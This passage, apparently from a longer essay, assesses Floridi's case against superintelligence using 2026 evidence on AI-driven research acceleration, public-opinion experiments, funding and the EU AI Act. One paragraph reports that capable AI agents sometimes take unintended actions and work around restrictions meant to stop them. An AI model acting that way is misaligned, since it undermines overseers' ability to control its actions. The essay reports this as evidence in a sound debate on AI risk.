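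Philosophers have disputed both parts of the thesis. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doubts both that the models lack intelligence and that they are agents. She wants to reserve the word "agent" for something that acts autonomously and that things can be "up to". *Transforming Agency* (2024), which warns of dangers in the phrase "agency without intelligence", also holds that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are not agents. For the question of risk, though, a gap in the 2004 definition matters more than whether the models are called agents. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* points out that the definition's three conditions leave out goals, although people usually build artificial systems to pursue them. Floridi has since closed this gap, telling Vilaça and Karasinski that AI separates intelligence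 from the ability to perform a task successfully "in view of a goal".

### Asked whether he had changed his mind

When his Brazilian interviewers asked whether generative AI had changed his criticism of the Singularitarians, Floridi said that the problem had become worse. People had seen machines do things they had thought almost impossible and concluded that the singularity was next. He still called the singularity science fiction. He gave the example of a chess program that can beat anybody but, if the building caught fire, would keep playing until it burned, while a human player would hear the alarm and leave.

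He also responded to an argument Chalmers had used, that since nature produced brains, engineers should eventually be able to produce something equivalent. Floridi said that nature also produced the solar system, and nobody thinks we can build one. The comparison is weak because engineers lack the matter and energy to build a solar system, however well they understand it. A brain is light and runs on very little power, so the obstacle to building an equivalent is our limited knowledge, which can grow.

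Floridi told the interviewers that Searle "was and is right" about the Chinese room, and that their recorded discussion is not very interesting because they agree. When Public Seminar asked whether Searle's criticism still stands, he answered "Absolutely". He described talk of machines that understand as a new animism, like seeing faces in clouds. His remaining disagreement with the AItheists is mainly about whether computers matter. He was harsher on the Singularitarians, comparing the singularity to astrology and recommending mockery over debate, for instance by showing how AI struggles with simple tasks.

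He has kept to this view through 2026. His book *La differenza fondamentale* came out in Italy in 2025 and in Spanish the next year, as Floridi (2026), *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"). In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, an interview published in September 2026 by a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, he explains that the fundamental difference is between acting and understanding. By then, his list of what machines do without understanding had grown to include translating, diagnosing, checking legal documents and the ability to "do advanced maths". His 2023 paper had described them as failing at the simplest maths. On superintelligence, he referred to a column he had written in February 2020 and said that he had not changed his mind. In the same month, Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, summed up his view as being that AI acts and produces effects without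 comprehending anything. By November he allowed for "a good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026). On 3 December, in Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he called the change that AI brings astonishing but still declined to call AI intelligence.

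### The record to December 2026

The 2022 rewrite contains two forecasts, which have fared differently. Floridi predicted that machines would perform more and more tasks, including some "beyond our abilities", and they have. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it.

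His other forecast was that nothing resembling an intelligent machine would emerge from current or foreseeable computer science. He can defend it against the Riemann proof by saying that the machine proved the theorem the way a dishwasher washes plates, without intelligence. Mathematics suits his theory, because a proof consists of symbols and rules and doesn't require a robot to act in the physical world. But if an abacus and a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis both have zero intelligence, then we can't use intelligence in Floridi's sense to predict what a machine will be able to do next, which is what people worried about superintelligence wanted to know.

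Good's argument depends on a narrower ability, designing machines, and by late 2026 there was evidence about this too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI helping with the research was the most likely cause of most of the speed-up.

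In the same month, OpenAI published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models.

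Machines now do part of the work of designing machines, the part of Good's argument that looked most like science fiction in 2016. They do not yet do it better than people, which Good's definition requires, and they still failed more than half of those few-hour tasks. A single doubling of speed is also not an intelligence explosion. McDermott's objection about shrinking gains still applies, because METR's estimate covers only one step and does not show how large later gains would be.

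Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. However, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The laboratories may differ, or they may be measuring different things, so neither METR's estimate nor DeepMind's report settles the question.

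Some evidence also supports Floridi's remarks about simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, building them from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. It is odd that a machine can help with the Riemann hypothesis and then misread a picture, but Floridi's theory makes this unevenness less surprising. Still, 86% on questions chosen to catch models out is not the vertical fall in performance he described in 2023.

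### Does danger require understanding?

The systems Floridi describes act on the world, learn from the result and change their own rules in pursuit of a goal. That is most of what people who warn about AI need for their argument. Neither Dafoe and Russell's optimization process nor Häggström's z-desires require a machine to understand anything. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* notes that Russell and Floridi both define AI in terms of agency. Since their definitions are similar, a dispute about understanding is unlikely to explain why Russell sees a possible catastrophe and Floridi sees a clever appliance.

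Floridi's story of the chess program in a burning building shows, as he intended, that the program is not superintelligent, but it also supports his opponents' argument. A system that keeps pursuing its goal while everything around it burns is close to what Eden meant by machines that are indifferent to us. A chess program can do no harm by ignoring a fire, but a system that could run a laboratory or a power grid might do a great deal if it likewise ignored everything outside its task.

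Floridi's reply is that people are in charge. He compares AI to a motorbike, which also outruns him, and says the real question is who drives it. In the ISSNAF interview he argues that a system without understanding cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it: "The task can be delegated. The responsibility cannot." This seems right as a claim about responsibility, but it does not establish that people can control the system, which is Russell's worry. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone, even if the lead has snapped and the owner can no longer restrain it.

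Enveloping, the rebuilding of the world to suit machines, is a better reason for calm, and Floridi could make more of it. He told Vilaça and Karasinski that his new car steers itself thanks to satellites and white lines, and that it would go nowhere on an open path in a remote corner of Brazil. If AI works only inside environments that people have prepared, then people have set the limits of where it can work. Floridi's case against superintelligence has always needed a separate reason to expect limits, and enveloping provides one.

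The trouble is that much already lies inside the boundary. Banks, laboratories, newspapers and governments run on software, which a language model can use without physical aids such as white lines. AI research lies inside as well, since it consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers. The activity that Good thought would set off an explosion therefore takes place in the kind of environment where, by Floridi's account, agency without intelligence does best. His theory gives a reason to expect slower progress in settings like muddy fields, but not in the design of machines.

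*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adopts Floridi's newer term "Artificial Agency" and treats conflict with human goals as a possible part of such agency. Reports from 2026, including Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, show that capable agents sometimes take actions nobody intended and work around restrictions meant to stop them. This suggests that capable action towards a goal is enough to cause problems, and that their severity depends on what the agent can do and how well people can supervise it. It does not prove that people will lose control, because they can still intervene.

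### What could count against Floridi

Floridi calls Singularitarianism irrefutable because it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". Whether his own position can be refuted depends on the claim.

Floridi says in Public Seminar that a result tells us nothing about the process or the source behind it. If so, no performance could refute his claim that machines do not understand, and a machine could win every prize in science while understanding no more than a dishwasher does. Failures such as Tay's, the Loebner contestants' and the false references of 2023 used to count as evidence for his view, but successes do not count against it. This is consistent, since failing a necessary condition for understanding settles the question and meeting it does not. But as the failures become rarer, he has to rely more on Searle's argument, which most of the evidence does not bear on. Evidence about what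 happens inside the machine might. If researchers found that a model assembling the jigsaw kept track of the figures in the painting and used them to place its pieces, Floridi would have to give up the analogy of the white pieces or explain why such tracking falls short of understanding.

His forecast is easier to test. Floridi set the condition in the 2022 rewrite, where he wrote that people should ignore the possibility of ultraintelligence unless someone shows that something in current or foreseeable computer science makes it "even remotely plausible". METR's estimate and OpenAI's figures are evidence of that kind, and a forecaster who took the condition seriously should have changed his view at least a little. He told ISSNAF that predictions with dates can be checked, which is a good rule. The aubergine bet followed it, but "Not now, not never" has no date.

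A new bet could use DeepMind's figure that 88% of code changes still need a person. If that share fell almost to zero over several years, at DeepMind and elsewhere, while models kept improving at the same pace or faster, machines would be designing better machines without much help, as Good said they would. Floridi would then lose the bet, whether or not the machines understood what they had done.

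## Whether fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms, and where people stand now

Floridi would rather discuss what people do with existing machines than what future machines might do, so the Aeon essay ends with practical advice. Floridi makes five recommendations:

1. AI should be environment-friendly. People need the smartest technologies they can build to tackle evils such as environmental disasters, war, famine and poverty.
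2. AI should be human-friendly. Those who use it should treat people "always as ends, never as mere means", a rule adapted from Kant.
3. AI's "stupidity" should work for human intelligence. Automation will destroy, change and create millions of jobs, so everyone should share the benefits and society should bear the costs.
4. AI's predictive power should serve freedom and autonomy. Marketing, nudging and crime-fighting should never undermine human dignity.
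5. AI should make people more human.

Floridi gives these five aims without policies to achieve them. He does not say, for example, who should pay a displaced worker, or when an advert that predicts a buyer's behaviour starts to undermine dignity. On the fifth aim, he only warns that misuse of smart technologies could harm most of humanity. Bostrom could accept all five, since none depends on superintelligence being implausible. They compete with work on superintelligence only if one takes attention or money from the other, as Floridi claims it does.

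### How the charge of distraction hardened

In the 2015 newsletter Floridi called Singularitarianism "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget about famine, poverty and terrorism. In the 2022 rewrite he objected on moral grounds, writing that it was "immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios" when 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. He added that the biggest existential threat was climate change. The editors of Nature made a similar criticism in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers.

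In 2024 Floridi also accused those promoting fears of superintelligence of bad faith. He told interviewers that earlier Singularitarians had believed in the danger, whereas those now promoting the story make money from it or run big laboratories. He gave the example of Musk, who signed a letter calling for a halt to AI development and soon afterwards began buying the technology for his own AI company. Floridi asked why anyone who really believed in the danger would not stop developing AI.

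*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* argues that a financial interest is a good reason not to take someone's word for something, but doesn't refute their argument. It is part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Many of the people who give warnings gain nothing from them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

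Coxon also offered an answer to Floridi's question. People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he said, but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. This isn't hypocrisy, because people can sincerely fear a machine and still build it if they expect a rival to build it anyway, though it may be a bad reason and is certainly a convenient one for a company. City AM also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways of slowing frontier AI.

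### What the public worries about

In 2023 an essay in the magazine Noema warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers". Testing this claim requires separate evidence for each group, because a survey of the public cannot show how foundations spend their money or what laws parliaments pass.

The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT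 rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures such as likelihood and size of impact.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than less, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

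One result in the second study favoured Floridi's view. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051 against 0.05). In the larger third study, the rating was instead 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

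This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't displace people's other worries, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. People can also rate all their worries higher at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space. The main outcomes all concerned AI, so the experiments do not test Floridi's larger complaint that people forget about water and climate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulation.

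### Where the money goes

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, accepts that AI carries long-term risks but argues that these receive "outsized resources" (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). Loi and colleagues attribute this to the way many funders of AI safety work compare outcomes, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would affect, including people not yet born. By this method, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives counts for as much as saving ten billion people for certain, which is more people than are alive today. They conclude that present harms, however serious, will always count for less.

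Their main figure is that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But that was the foundation's total for AI safety of all kinds from 2017 to 2023, about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given away. Much of the rest went to causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics.

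Their evidence about companies is weaker. They checked job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research posts on societal impacts than on what they call speculative scenarios. They give no counts, and one day's vacancies do not show how many people already work on each subject.

Neither finding shows that money spent on superintelligence would otherwise have gone to present harms from AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes AI ethics as dealing mostly with the harms of existing systems, such as bias and deepfakes, and AI safety as dealing mostly with the risk that people lose control of more capable ones. If the two fields share a fixed amount of funding, Häggström argues, more for one leaves less for the other. But interest in AI safety might also increase the total by persuading people that AI's effects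 on society matter, and AI ethics could then gain as well.

Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald suggesting that, after two open letters about extreme risks from AI drew wide publicity in spring 2023, attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially over the rest of the year. The letters may not have caused this growth, since ChatGPT's success was also drawing attention to AI issues of every kind. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention and resources are fixed, so that concern about extreme risks must take them from present harms.

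Floridi's version of the complaint is stronger here than AlgorithmWatch's. A foundation's budget is nearly fixed, and this foundation also pays for global health, so some of the $336 million could have gone to poor people's health instead. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But "rich-world preoccupation" is a poor description of its giving. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that Coefficient gives the gains from certain investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy grants free of financial interest in AI companies. It expects these gifts to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

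### What lawmakers have done

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of harm. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for systems that help employers, schools, banks and police make decisions about people. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice for these developers lists loss of control as one of those risks.

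The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, already contained bans and rules for high-risk uses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, recount how the Commission's president later repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of one of the groups drafting the code. Lawmakers therefore added rules about extreme risks to a law about present harms and kept the earlier rules. But the text of one law cannot show how regulators will divide their time when they enforce it, and other governments may have chosen differently.

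Some politicians share Floridi's worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe. The article also criticises wealthy countries for ranking existential risk first while harms such as misinformation in Kenya were already happening. Human extinction would affect Kenya too, but it is fair to ask who decides which risk comes first.

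### When is attention a distraction?

Häggström started his essay expecting to find ethicists and safety researchers accusing each other equally, but he found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He works mainly on the safety side, so his reading of the quarrel may be biased. But the quarrel does depend, as he says, on whether the existential risk is real. Money should move to present harms if it isn't, but if it is, telling people to stop discussing it is dangerous.

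Floridi's charge that work on superintelligence distracts from present harms depends on his claim that superintelligence is utterly implausible. He has to establish that claim first, so the charge isn't a separate reason to ignore the subject.

Floridi would also need to show that the people concerned could do more good elsewhere. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a comparison of how Floridi and Bostrom write about the future, describes Bostrom's preference for "elastic" problems, which extra effort can solve much faster. Bostrom thinks world peace is highly desirable, but that a few more people working on it would hardly matter because so many already do. He is comparing what one more person can achieve, whereas Floridi compares the size of problems. On clean water, Floridi might be right even by Bostrom's standard, since a modest sum can pay for a well, but a mathematician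 who studies AI may be harder to move to other useful work.

Simeone explains Bostrom's and Floridi's priorities with a distinction from the environmental writer Rob Nixon. Spectacular violence is sudden and visible, like an explosion, while slow violence builds up out of sight, like pollution. Bostrom's superintelligence fits the first kind, since it could overturn the world within hours. Floridi directs attention to slow harms, and Simeone adds the example of GPT-3, an early language model that absorbed prejudices from its training text. She suggests that the spectacular story holds an audience better. That may well be true of film-makers and editors, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants still found the ordinary harms more likely. Simeone also notes that Bostrom rests his case partly on steady, incremental progress in AI, which makes the contrast less sharp.

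### More than two camps

Floridi's two churches, the Singularitarians and the AItheists, each combine answers to four separate questions: whether superintelligence is likely soon, whether it would be dangerous, whether machines understand anything, and what deserves priority. Several groups answer these questions in ways that fit neither church.

Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. Häggström counts the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them, and says they mainly fear excessive regulation. Many accelerationists expect and welcome superintelligence, so they accept the first Singularitarian dogma and reject the second.

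In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They think people can stay in control and should concentrate on making society resilient. Floridi had also said in 2020 that AI should be treated as a "normal technology", "neither as a miracle nor as a plague" (quoted by Simeone). But Narayanan and Kapoor base their view on the speed of adoption, which researchers can measure, while Floridi bases his mainly on AI's lack of a mind.

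The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, ordinary harms such as disinformation and surveillance weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity, but it doesn't estimate by how much. If this is right, someone who works on disinformation is also working on existential risk, and efforts to reduce present harms and existential risk compete much less.

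| | Is superintelligence likely soon? | Would it be dangerous? | Do machines understand? | What deserves priority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi | No | Yes | No | Misuse of technology, climate, poverty |
| Häggström | Quite possibly | Yes | Not needed for danger | Extreme risks and present harms |
| Accelerationists | Many say yes | Mostly no | No shared view | Faster progress |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | They expect people to keep control | Not central | Resilience |
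| Kasirzadeh | Not needed for catastrophe | It could be | Not central | Accumulating harms as well as sudden ones |

Floridi and Häggström agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Their practical disagreement is about how likely one is, and a label such as "believer in true AI" hides this.

Some organisations work on both kinds of risk. The Future of Life Institute, known for its warnings about human extinction, grades AI companies on safety. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging present harm.

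In November 2026 people from nearly all these groups signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the statement appeared the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

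The signatories include Soares, who expects superintelligence to be lethal, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued against fears of an AI takeover, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movements behind much AI safety work. They could sign without agreeing about superintelligence because the wording attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic and does not itself predict a catastrophe. Signing did require agreeing that Anthropic is unsafe and reckless, but each signatory could have a different harm in mind.

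Soares accuses Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about. Floridi made a very similar accusation in 2024, when he said that people who believed their own warnings would stop. But Soares makes his because he thinks the danger is real, and he wants the company to stop building the technology rather than stop talking about it.
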